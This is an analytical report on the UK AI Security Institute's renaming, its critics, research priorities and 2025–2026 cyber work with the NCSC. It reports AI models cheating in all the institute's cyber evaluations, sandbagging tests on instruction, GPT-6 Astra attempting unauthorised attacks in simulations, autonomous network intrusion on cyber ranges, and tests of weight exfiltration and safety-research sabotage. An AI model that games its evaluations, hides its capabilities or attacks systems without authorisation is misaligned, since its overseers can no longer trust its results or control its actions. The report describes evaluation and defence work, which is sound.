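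The omission is striking because US Vice President JD Vance had raised the theft of AI that same week. In his Paris speech, he accused some authoritarian governments of having "stolen and used AI" for military intelligence and surveillance, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

A few statements come close to addressing the subject. Kyle named LASR as a partner, and most of LASR's research is about defending AI systems. He also described the NCSC as the national authority for cyber security, "including AI". The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) lists "securing the supply chain for advanced AI" as a topic to explore, but the agreement is voluntary, and the phrase could as easily mean protecting chips and data centres as preventing the theft of model weights.

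The gap may have a fairly ordinary explanation. DSIT also worked on the security of AI outside the institute, and before the renaming it had told the UK Parliament that it had published a code of practice on AI cyber security and hoped to develop it into a global standard. The 2023 plan also included the subject in the institute's scope, so Kyle could have mentioned it in February, but it was only a small part of that plan.

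The research agenda went somewhat further than the minister. It included plans to test whether an AI system could, without human monitors noticing, slip flaws into code that weakened the protection of a developer's model weights. It also proposed testing whether a model could break into a developer's network and copy the weights, possibly using simulated networks with different levels of protection. Because the attacker in these tests is an AI system, a developer could learn from them how well its network would resist an automated attack, but not whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe one of its engineers.

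### Why the government did it

Kyle said the new name matched what the public would expect such a body to do. He argued that businesses adopt only technology they trust, so security would help growth, and he assured the industry that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He also cited the institute's own results from 2024, when models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time and testers found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. Those results justify more work on weapons and cyber attacks, but they aren't a reason to stop looking at bias.

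Many commentators suggested another motive, which was to please the new American administration. Meyer thought the renaming looked like part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* suggested that Britain might follow the United States in relying on lightly regulated innovation for growth. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reported a common media view that the refusal to sign in Paris was one of several moves to stay on good terms with Washington and avoid tariffs. Downing Street had said of the Paris decision, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that the refusal could instead show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley, given Britain's continued spending on the institute.

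The evidence for American influence is circumstantial, but some of it is good. The timing fits, although people outside Trump's circle also disliked the word "safety". Axios reported that a bipartisan bill to replace the US AI Safety Institute with a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" had cleared a congressional committee in 2024. The line about freedom of speech is stronger evidence, because the institute had no work on the subject to give up and Vance had just told the Paris summit that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". The line was most likely included for an American audience.

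Alignment with Washington explains the research programme much less well. Vance had said he was not in Paris to talk about AI safety. Three days later, in Munich, Kyle warned that people could lose control of advanced AI and instructed the institute to test more models.

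## What critics said the renaming cost, and what happened next

Some people in the security industry welcomed the new name. In SC UK's *More Than a Name*, Suzanne Button of Elastic called it a pragmatic shift in focus to tangible, immediate risks, though she added that "safety and security must work in tandem". Joseph Carson of Delinea was less enthusiastic, valuing the institute's research but saying organisations also had to strengthen their own defences. Both companies sell security products, so they had some interest in the government taking security seriously.

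Researchers and campaigners were mostly critical. They objected to the loss of work on bias and worried about faulty models, AI in defence and Britain's standing abroad. The institute has since published enough to test some of these criticisms.

### The objection over bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest criticism, which Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes at length. Birtwistle accepted that a government has to deal with national security threats and praised the quick action on criminal misuse. But he said ministers had promised to tackle a wide range of harms through the institute and had now "explicitly cut out" bias without making clear who would take it on. He also wanted the government to keep studying AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

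Birtwistle's best evidence that AI was already discriminating against people came from the *International AI Safety Report*. Ten days later, Kyle cited the same report to Parliament to warn that models might become dangerous without human direction. In remarks reported by The Independent, Birtwistle pointed to scandals that biased systems had caused in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. A pandemic started with a chatbot's help was still a forecast in February 2025. A government can reasonably put a rarer but much larger danger first, and Kyle partly made that argument when he said the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks". He also said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, a claim that is easier to check.

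Both sides claimed public support, though neither cited a survey. A government spokesperson told SC UK that the institute was now "precisely where the British public expects it to be". Birtwistle thought the change was out of step with what the public wanted, and warned that neglecting bias could turn people against AI.

The founding plan also covered bias, so Ian Hogarth's reply that security had been the focus from the start doesn't answer Birtwistle's criticism.

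Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, argued that if the government lost interest in what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide for themselves. That is a reasonable worry about British policy, but the institute had no power over training data under its old name either.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance

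Kyle had pointed to two programmes that were supposed to address bias. The first, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was nearly over when he wrote to Onwurah. It funded four projects and ended in March 2025, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025).

Coefficient Systems ran the project most relevant to frontier models, a test of automated recruitment. Its researchers had a language model write nearly identical CVs for four jobs, changing only the candidates' names. They asked nine models to rank the candidates 200 times for each job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction varied with the job. One model favoured black candidates and women for a post in human resources, and Asian candidates and men for a post in software engineering. An employer who checked a model on only one kind of job would therefore get a misleading picture of its bias.

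Researchers at King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It did worse for people with short medical records, including younger patients, and its training data had too few women. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in software that alerts tutors about their students. The Alan Turing Institute tested a model that judges the mood of financial news and found no significant difference between texts about the Global North and the Global South, though the model was inconsistent on real news reports. DSIT concluded that all four projects had found some bias. These findings were good evidence that the problem was widespread, but the programme, which Kyle had offered as an answer to it, had already closed.

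DSIT had also broken up its specialist team, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which was founded in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and had been the hub of the government's work on responsible technology. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced in January, three weeks before the institute's renaming, that the unit's staff would move to other parts of DSIT. The stated aim was to put specialists closer to the people adopting AI. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, confirmed the split to Parliament that October. When the Prime Minister broke up DSIT in July 2026, the Government Digital Service, which had taken on the unit's work with the public sector, went to the culture department, while AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office. It is now hard to identify anyone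 in government whose main job is to deal with biased AI.

AI assurance, the second programme, has grown. In September 2025 DSIT announced an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). The following January, Horton (2026) reported in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* that the government was investing £10.5 million in a centre at the National Physical Laboratory to develop tools that help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Horton described the centre as a central pillar of the fund, and if its money came from there, only £0.5 million was left for anything else. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* names the institute alongside the laboratory as leading the measurement work.

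These tools could well include tests for discrimination, but they will help only where someone asks for those tests. The growing demand that techUK describes from investors, insurers and procurement teams is for assurance in general.

### What the institute published

AISI's blog lists 72 posts between the renaming and 26 October 2026. Sorted by title and summary, which is a rough method, they divide as follows:

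| Main subject | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment, human control and unsanctioned behaviour by models | 17 |
| Cyber attack and defence | 9 |
| Effects on people and society | 6 |
| Fraud, abuse images and other crime | 3 |
| Biology | 2 |
| Testing methods, safeguards, software tools, partnerships and news | 35 |

None of the 72 titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination, but this is weak evidence that the institute stopped studying them, because none of the 25 posts from the year before the renaming did either. The institute's study of biased career advice was part of a longer post about evaluations, and a later paper could include similar work without mentioning it in the title or summary. Still, given Kyle's letter and the research agenda, the institute most likely did stop, which makes this the one clearly documented loss. A test like Coefficient's would be cheap to repeat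 on each new frontier model, but nothing on the blog suggests that the institute does so.

The table is a poor guide to work that the institute keeps secret. For example, only two posts are about biology, although weapons have been a priority since 2023. The table is a better guide to research on how AI affects people, which the institute has less reason to hide. The institute labelled one of the 25 earlier posts and four of the 72 later ones "Human Influence", so by this crude measure the subject did not shrink.

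### Persuasion, voters and flattery

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 people. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for one of 707 positions, using strategies such as storytelling or an emphasis on facts. They compared participants' opinions after the conversation with those of a control group that had no such conversation, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

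AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* found that telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one percentage point to persuasiveness. Extra training on examples of persuasive conversations mattered more than a model's size, and made a small open model at least as persuasive as much larger frontier models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

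The result for small models also matters for security, because it suggests that a foreign state could build a persuasive chatbot by retraining a public model and would not need to steal a frontier one. The chatbot might not change many minds, however, because the strongest effects came from long, detailed conversations, which AISI acknowledges people may not choose to have outside an experiment.

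A study of voters was more reassuring. Researchers from the institute, the government's AI Policy Directorate, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 2,499 people in Britain around the July 2024 general election. They reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look up political information in the week before the vote.

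The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, who rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Each participant researched two of the topics with a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the claims again. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that both groups learned almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be persuasive. This is compatible with the fall in accuracy in the *Science* study, since a chatbot can make more false claims and still leave people better informed if most of what it tells them is true. The trials used short sessions and a few models in one country, so they can't rule out effects that take longer to appear.

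Worries about biased answers partly prompted the voter study, so it is the closest the institute came to the subject it had dropped. But the trials measured what users learned, not whether chatbots treat some groups of people worse than others. The survey also took place seven months before the renaming, so it is weak evidence that social research continued afterwards.

The work from 2026 is better evidence. In April the institute published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The paper found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites the institute's paper. In June the institute released a test in five languages of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It also ran a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity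 on common tasks. The pilot is relevant to Birtwistle's concern about jobs, although higher productivity could mean either more jobs or fewer.

After the renaming, the AI Security Institute also set up a Societal Resilience team. Its concerns include chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm, AI tools that undermine learning in schools, and financial instability as AI agents interact. Critics had expected the institute to stop working on social harms like these.

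Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, had written that the British and American institutes "now focus only on security risks", and that the new agenda left little room for societal resilience or human influence. The studies since then contradict this. Rachovitsa was more accurate in noting that the institute's public material no longer referred to "societal impacts", "unequal outcomes" or "public accountability". Research on societal impacts continued under another name, but research on unequal outcomes apparently stopped.

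### Child sexual abuse images

The renaming brought more attention to one social harm, AI-generated child sexual abuse material. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes a protocol that the institute and the child safety organisation Thorn published in December 2025 for companies that develop or host AI models. The protocol covers ways to stop people from prompting or adapting a model to make abuse images, and ways for hosting sites to monitor misuse and restrict access. The Internet Watch Foundation had found 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month.

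British law forbids anyone to create these images for any purpose, so developers could not directly test whether their models would produce them. The institute helped to shape legislation, introduced in November 2025, that lets the government authorise a few organisations to run such tests. The institute and the Home Office still had to consult experts on the conditions when the protocol came out.

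The protocol is guidance that companies can ignore. AISI also accepts that testing before release cannot prevent all misuse, particularly misuse of open models that offenders run on their own computers. It has not reported an experiment or any measured reduction in abuse. Still, the institute had done more than "explore" the area, the word used in its agenda seven months earlier.

### Faulty models and research on alignment

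The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned on the day of the renaming that Britain might neglect AI systems that go wrong without anyone misusing them. The American group argued that "security" usually implies an attacker, but that a badly made model could cause a disaster in a power grid or a financial market without one. It compared focusing only on misuse to checking the pilot's identity but not the aeroplane's safety. The group had little objection to the name itself, and told American policymakers they could copy it as long as their own institute kept working on both problems.

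The institute kept working on the risks that critics feared it would neglect. Alignment and control make up the largest single research subject in its posts, and it kept measuring related abilities in AI models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sometimes deliberately underperform in tests when researchers told them to. The institute had not yet seen models attempt either spontaneously.

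It also began to fund a good deal of outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. The project's funding grew from over £15 million at launch to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries.

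One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. Another went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

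The £27 million is nearly 60 times what the Fairness Innovation Challenge paid out. That is a fair indication of priorities, although much of the money came from outside the British government. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The announcement does not list the institute's own contribution.

Future funding on this scale is less certain. In February AISI promised to open applications for another round in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* website later stated that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

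Ordinary malfunctions have received less attention. The Societal Resilience team is concerned about people in critical infrastructure relying on a model's wrong answers, among other problems, but none of the blog's titles or summaries describes a study of this. The Center for AI Policy's criticism, which used the example of a power grid, therefore remains partly fair.

### Defence and dependence on companies

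Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about what the institute would do with Dstl. Khlaaf took their partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. These models have vulnerabilities, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they were trained on. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the institute might investigate these vulnerabilities, but feared that superficial tests would give the systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. Khlaaf thought evaluators had to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

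This was the only criticism that dealt directly with the security of AI. The institute has since done serious work on models' weaknesses, including the poisoning study and an automated method, published in February 2026, for breaking the strongest safeguards. But this research concerns models in general, and the results of the institute's work with Dstl are secret. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has properly tested the specific systems that the armed forces use, so they can't confirm or dismiss Khlaaf's main fear.

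The institute is not insulated from industry. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, announced one with Microsoft in May 2026, and takes money for alignment research from companies whose models it tests. There is no public evidence that a company has influenced a result. In September 2026, seven months after announcing OpenAI's contribution, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An institute controlled by OpenAI would be very unlikely to have published that finding. It would be harder to detect if the institute chose not to run a test, or kept a finding private to protect its access.

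### Washington and Britain's standing abroad

The American AI Safety Institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department wanted it to combat national security risks, prevent "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of international standards, according to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Carvao (2025) described this as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. In May 2026 an associated group, the AI Safety Consortium, also dropped "safety" from its name. The National (2026) reported that the group would concentrate on innovation and adoption, in line with President Trump's AI action plan.

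Britain renamed its institute more than three months before the United States did, so it may have anticipated the American name but did not copy it. The American change also went further. Rachovitsa reports that the US standards agency told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The closest British parallel in Rachovitsa's account is Kyle's objection to the institute's staff working on bias and freedom of expression. Kyle also never gave the institute a job comparable to CAISI's task of fighting foreign regulation.

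Rachovitsa argued that Britain had undermined its own work by retreating from the broad idea of safety it had persuaded other countries to adopt. It had hosted the first AI safety summit, started the *International AI Safety Report* and founded the first institute of its kind, which other countries copied. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the change in Britain and America by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The two countries also proposed a new name for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but according to Rachovitsa the proposal failed.

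By February 2026 the institute was referring to the international group it belonged to as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had remained active in the group and helped lead two joint testing exercises that the United States skipped. In 2026 the institute made an agreement with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on the safety and security of advanced AI. The institute also kept working with its American counterpart, CAISI, and in July the two published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open model.

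Other governments evidently still want to work with the institute, so the renaming did not isolate it. The public record is not enough to tell whether Britain would have had more influence if it had signed the Paris declaration and kept the old name, or would have lost American cooperation. Australia and Canada, at least, have kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

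## 2025 and 2026: working with the NCSC and the intelligence agencies

The institute's most visible security partner in Britain is the NCSC. The two have published together, and the NCSC advises on the design of the institute's cyber tests and uses the results when it warns British companies. The NCSC also advises AI developers, as the NPSA does, and helped the institute after a test went wrong in July 2026. Much less is public about the institute's dealings with MI5 or the rest of GCHQ, although a GCHQ official was the institute's director for about a year.

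### Directors from inside and outside intelligence

Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, had spent much of his career at the centre of government. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists jobs running the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office, planning strategy for the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and working on Brexit. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim head of AI, with the institute among his responsibilities.

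Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him that autumn as interim director. The institute confirmed the appointment after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. His official biography, the UK government's *Interim Director*, describes him as a senior national security leader who had run an AI research lab, helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents, and advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington.

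Transformer expected the appointment to cement the institute's focus on national security and strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety". The prediction of closer links seems to have been right, since the institute's biggest joint projects with the NCSC date from Beaumont's time as director. But the institute does not seem to have moved away from safety. Under Beaumont it also awarded its alignment grants and, as it reported in April 2026, tested whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research.

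Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute, would take over as director. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had been head of safety in the original taskforce and later ran the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. By the end of November, the institute's page for their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) described both men as its directors. The published accounts of their careers mention no job in an intelligence agency.

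The institute also lost its chief technology officer, Jade Leung. She gave up that post and her second job as the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair of the institute and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

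A GCHQ official therefore ran the institute for a year and then returned to GCHQ, knowing how the institute works and whom to call there. That knowledge probably matters more to the relationship than any formal agreement, but it doesn't mean that GCHQ controls the institute.

### Staff and money

The institute had more than 30 researchers in its technical team in May 2024, nine months before it was renamed, and now has over 100 technical staff. The renaming may have had little to do with this growth, because the institute was already hiring fast, with 23 researchers joining in the few months before February 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been very good at attracting technical talent, even though it pays less than the private sector. The institute doesn't say how many of its staff have come from the intelligence agencies.

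Budgets are harder to compare. In 2023 the government promised to maintain the taskforce's level of funding. Since then the AI Security Institute has described its funding and computing resources to job applicants as "substantial", without giving a sum. It also advertises more than £15 million in research grants, but that total does not indicate its annual budget. These figures do not show whether the institute received additional funding when it was renamed.

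### What secret knowledge adds to a test

Links with the agencies are most useful in tests that depend on classified information. Suppose evaluators ask a model how to make a chemical weapon. Those outside government can check the answer only against published science. A government specialist may know that a published method fails, or that most people who try it get stuck at a step the textbooks skip, and so can tell whether the answer is dangerous or only looks dangerous.

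Intelligence about hostile groups helps similarly. If the agencies know what a group has tried and which skill it lacks, evaluators can test whether a model would provide that skill. The NCSC helps victims of serious cyber attacks, many of whom never publish the details, so it knows better than most outsiders how real networks fail.

Secrecy also protects the tests. A published test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it was trained on the answers.

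The drawback is that outsiders can't check the work. If the institute tells ministers that a model would be little help to a terrorist, an outside scientist can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to detect it. A developer without security-cleared staff might also learn that its model failed a test but not get enough detail to fix the problem.

The institute does publish some biology research. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked well as a safeguard for open protein models, but might not survive later retraining. It also tested whether AI agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, since restricting access to a tool is less useful if an agent can recreate it. Both studies were designed to test how well protections hold up, rather than to measure how much a chatbot would help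 someone make a weapon, which is the result a government would have most reason to keep secret.

Ministers nevertheless ask the public to rely on the secret work. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, the UK government said that, thanks to the institute, no other government was better equipped to understand frontier AI, and that the institute gave it an independently verified assessment of what models can do. The assessments are independent of the companies that build the models, which is valuable, but the letter's readers could not verify the classified ones. They also could not verify the dozens of vulnerabilities that, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has found in frontier models before release.

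Outsiders can examine much of the institute's software, including Inspect, an open-source testing tool that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Much more is public about hacking than about weapons, partly because the NCSC wants companies to act on the results.

### Reporting broken safeguards

The NCSC and AISI published a joint post in September 2025 on what people should do when they find a way around an AI model's safeguards. AISI said the post explored how far cyber security methods could help.

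The method is vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker, gives the maker time to fix it, and only then publishes. Some companies pay for such reports. In AI, the flaw is a prompt or technique that makes a model give help it should refuse.

The comparison with software bugs works up to a point. Reporting a technique privately is clearly better than posting it on social media, and a developer that pays for reports will hear about more problems. But a software bug is usually in a particular piece of code, which a patch can fix. A model's refusals come largely from its training, so a developer may block one wording and leave many others that work just as well. The same technique may also work against several companies' models, so the finder has to decide whom to tell. And nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

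A technique that reliably gets a model to give advice on pathogens is a serious enough flaw to need a confidential process, while one that gets it to swear hardly is. The institute's own automated attack, published five months later, counts as serious, since AISI says it can generate techniques that work across many requests against the best-defended systems.

This part of the partnership is almost all about security from AI. Better reporting helps a developer strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controls, but it would not help against a foreign state that had copied the weights.

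### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best public evidence of what attackers could do with AI comes from the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. They are a harder test than the capture-the-flag exercises described earlier, because taking over a company's network requires a long series of steps and the attacker has to work out what to do after each one.

The institute tested seven models on two of its own ranges early in 2026. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

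A 30% success rate is more serious than it sounds, since an attacker who fails can usually try again. But the institute had made the network easy to attack by including a weak path for the model to find. It also learned during the year that such scores depend heavily on test conditions. Models could do harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a test with a low limit can understate the danger. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators therefore must check how a model reached its goal before they count a success.

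The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, came next and took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended defensive practices, and nobody had deliberately added a way to break in.

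In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute reported that both of these OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
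| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As well as applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which the institute had not seen before on its ranges. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's scheme for rating dangerous abilities.

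De Zoete wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". This is a problem for measurement as well as security, because when one model always fails a test and its successors always pass, the test cannot measure how far the successors exceed it. The institute took five months to build Zero Energy and will need a harder test to learn much more about models at this level.

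Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. No security team was watching the network, while at a real company someone might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. A setup error gave the models a head start, so their times and costs probably look somewhat better than they should. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network.

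A hostile state's spy who copied the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra would want to run the model roughly as the institute tested it, with the safeguards missing. The range result is therefore a fair indication of what a thief would gain, and a good argument for protecting the weights. It is weaker evidence of how hard the theft would be, because a frontier developer presumably has better defences than Zero Energy, with people watching them, and the institute has published no range result for a copy of a developer's own network.

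A state may not need to steal a closed model's weights if it can wait for an open model that is as capable. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On the longer range tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model from November 2025. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. This is an extrapolation from a few models, but it means that keeping weights secret may keep a capability from other states for only months.

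### Using the same models for defence

Defenders can also use AI to search for weaknesses, starting with their own systems. In another joint publication in spring 2026, the institute and the NCSC discussed how defenders could use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. The government then tried using AI to find weaknesses in real code.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran the pilot with specialists from the institute and the NCSC. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* gives the reason for the pilot, which is that a high benchmark score does not always mean a model can find and fix real flaws. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met each week and used frontier models to look for weaknesses in code the government had already made public. Sharing this code with an AI company needed little extra review because anyone, including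 attackers, could already read it.

The organisers let the teams devise their own methods. One team ran six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions, and then had a person check every finding. Another began with ordinary scanning software, then had a model investigate the results and assess whether several small flaws could combine into a serious attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into instructions that other staff could reuse.

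Together they reported 407 findings. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass a login, see private data or run their own code on a government system. In one case, an outsider could have hijacked the automated processes behind an important digital service by posting a comment on its public code page. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

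The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 a finding. That is cheap, but it excludes the time of the people who ran the models and checked the results. The number of findings is also less impressive than it looks, because the departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre did not publish a breakdown by severity. The Centre also warned that models produce possible findings much faster than people can check them, and that a badly planned search can overwhelm a small security team.

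The teams found that how they used a model mattered more than which one they chose, and that many models slightly behind the frontier were about as good at scanning code when the task was well designed. This applies as much to attackers as to defenders, so a criminal looking for flaws in public code may do quite well without the best model.

On 12 October 2026 the government announced that two pilots had found over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports this a little loosely, because its summary omits the word "potential" and says that the pilots had "identified and addressed" the vulnerabilities. If the 407 findings are part of the total, the other pilot produced around 600 or more, but the announcement does not describe that pilot's methods or how serious its findings were. The Government Cyber Coordination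 Centre had planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that is not public. That would be a better test of the method's value to government, since fewer outsiders have read private code.

The institute also used frontier models to search for mistakes in its own cloud systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July, describes a two-week exercise in which staff used the models to examine its research platform. This exercise was closer to the security of AI than most of the joint work, because an organisation that tests unreleased models is an attractive target, but it protected the institute and not the developers who supply the models.

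### From test results to public warnings

The NCSC's role is to turn such results into advice that ordinary companies can follow. The government quickly made the Mythos test part of its message. By 16 April 2026 ministers had sent their letter to business leaders, which told them to plan for a rapid rise in AI capabilities over the next year. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked the letter to the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attack than any model it had tested before. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar case in a letter to the Financial Times and urged organisations to improve their basic security.

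In June, the Five Eyes alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. The NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, was more upbeat at a security conference in London that month. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that he said government staff were using the new models to discover flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

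By September the NCSC was giving more weight to the ways AI helps attackers. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. The pilot shows part of the reason, which is that a department has to check each finding and avoid breaking a public service when it fixes one, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Evidence of real harm was still thin at that point. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

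That changed in the autumn. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) states that victims in several sectors had reported intruders using AI-driven hacking software designed for security testing. Many of these attackers relied on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

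This fits the more cautious forecast in the NCSC's annual review. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them quicker and more efficient. It fits less well with the results from the Zero Energy range, where the models found their own way into a well-defended network. Those results show what the best models can do without safeguards, while the November reports describe what attackers were doing with whatever AI tools they could get. Both are reasons to improve defences, but only the November reports are evidence that British organisations were already being attacked in this way.

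The NCSC also warned in *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. The NCSC wants organisations to spend more on security, so it has some reason to state this forecast strongly.

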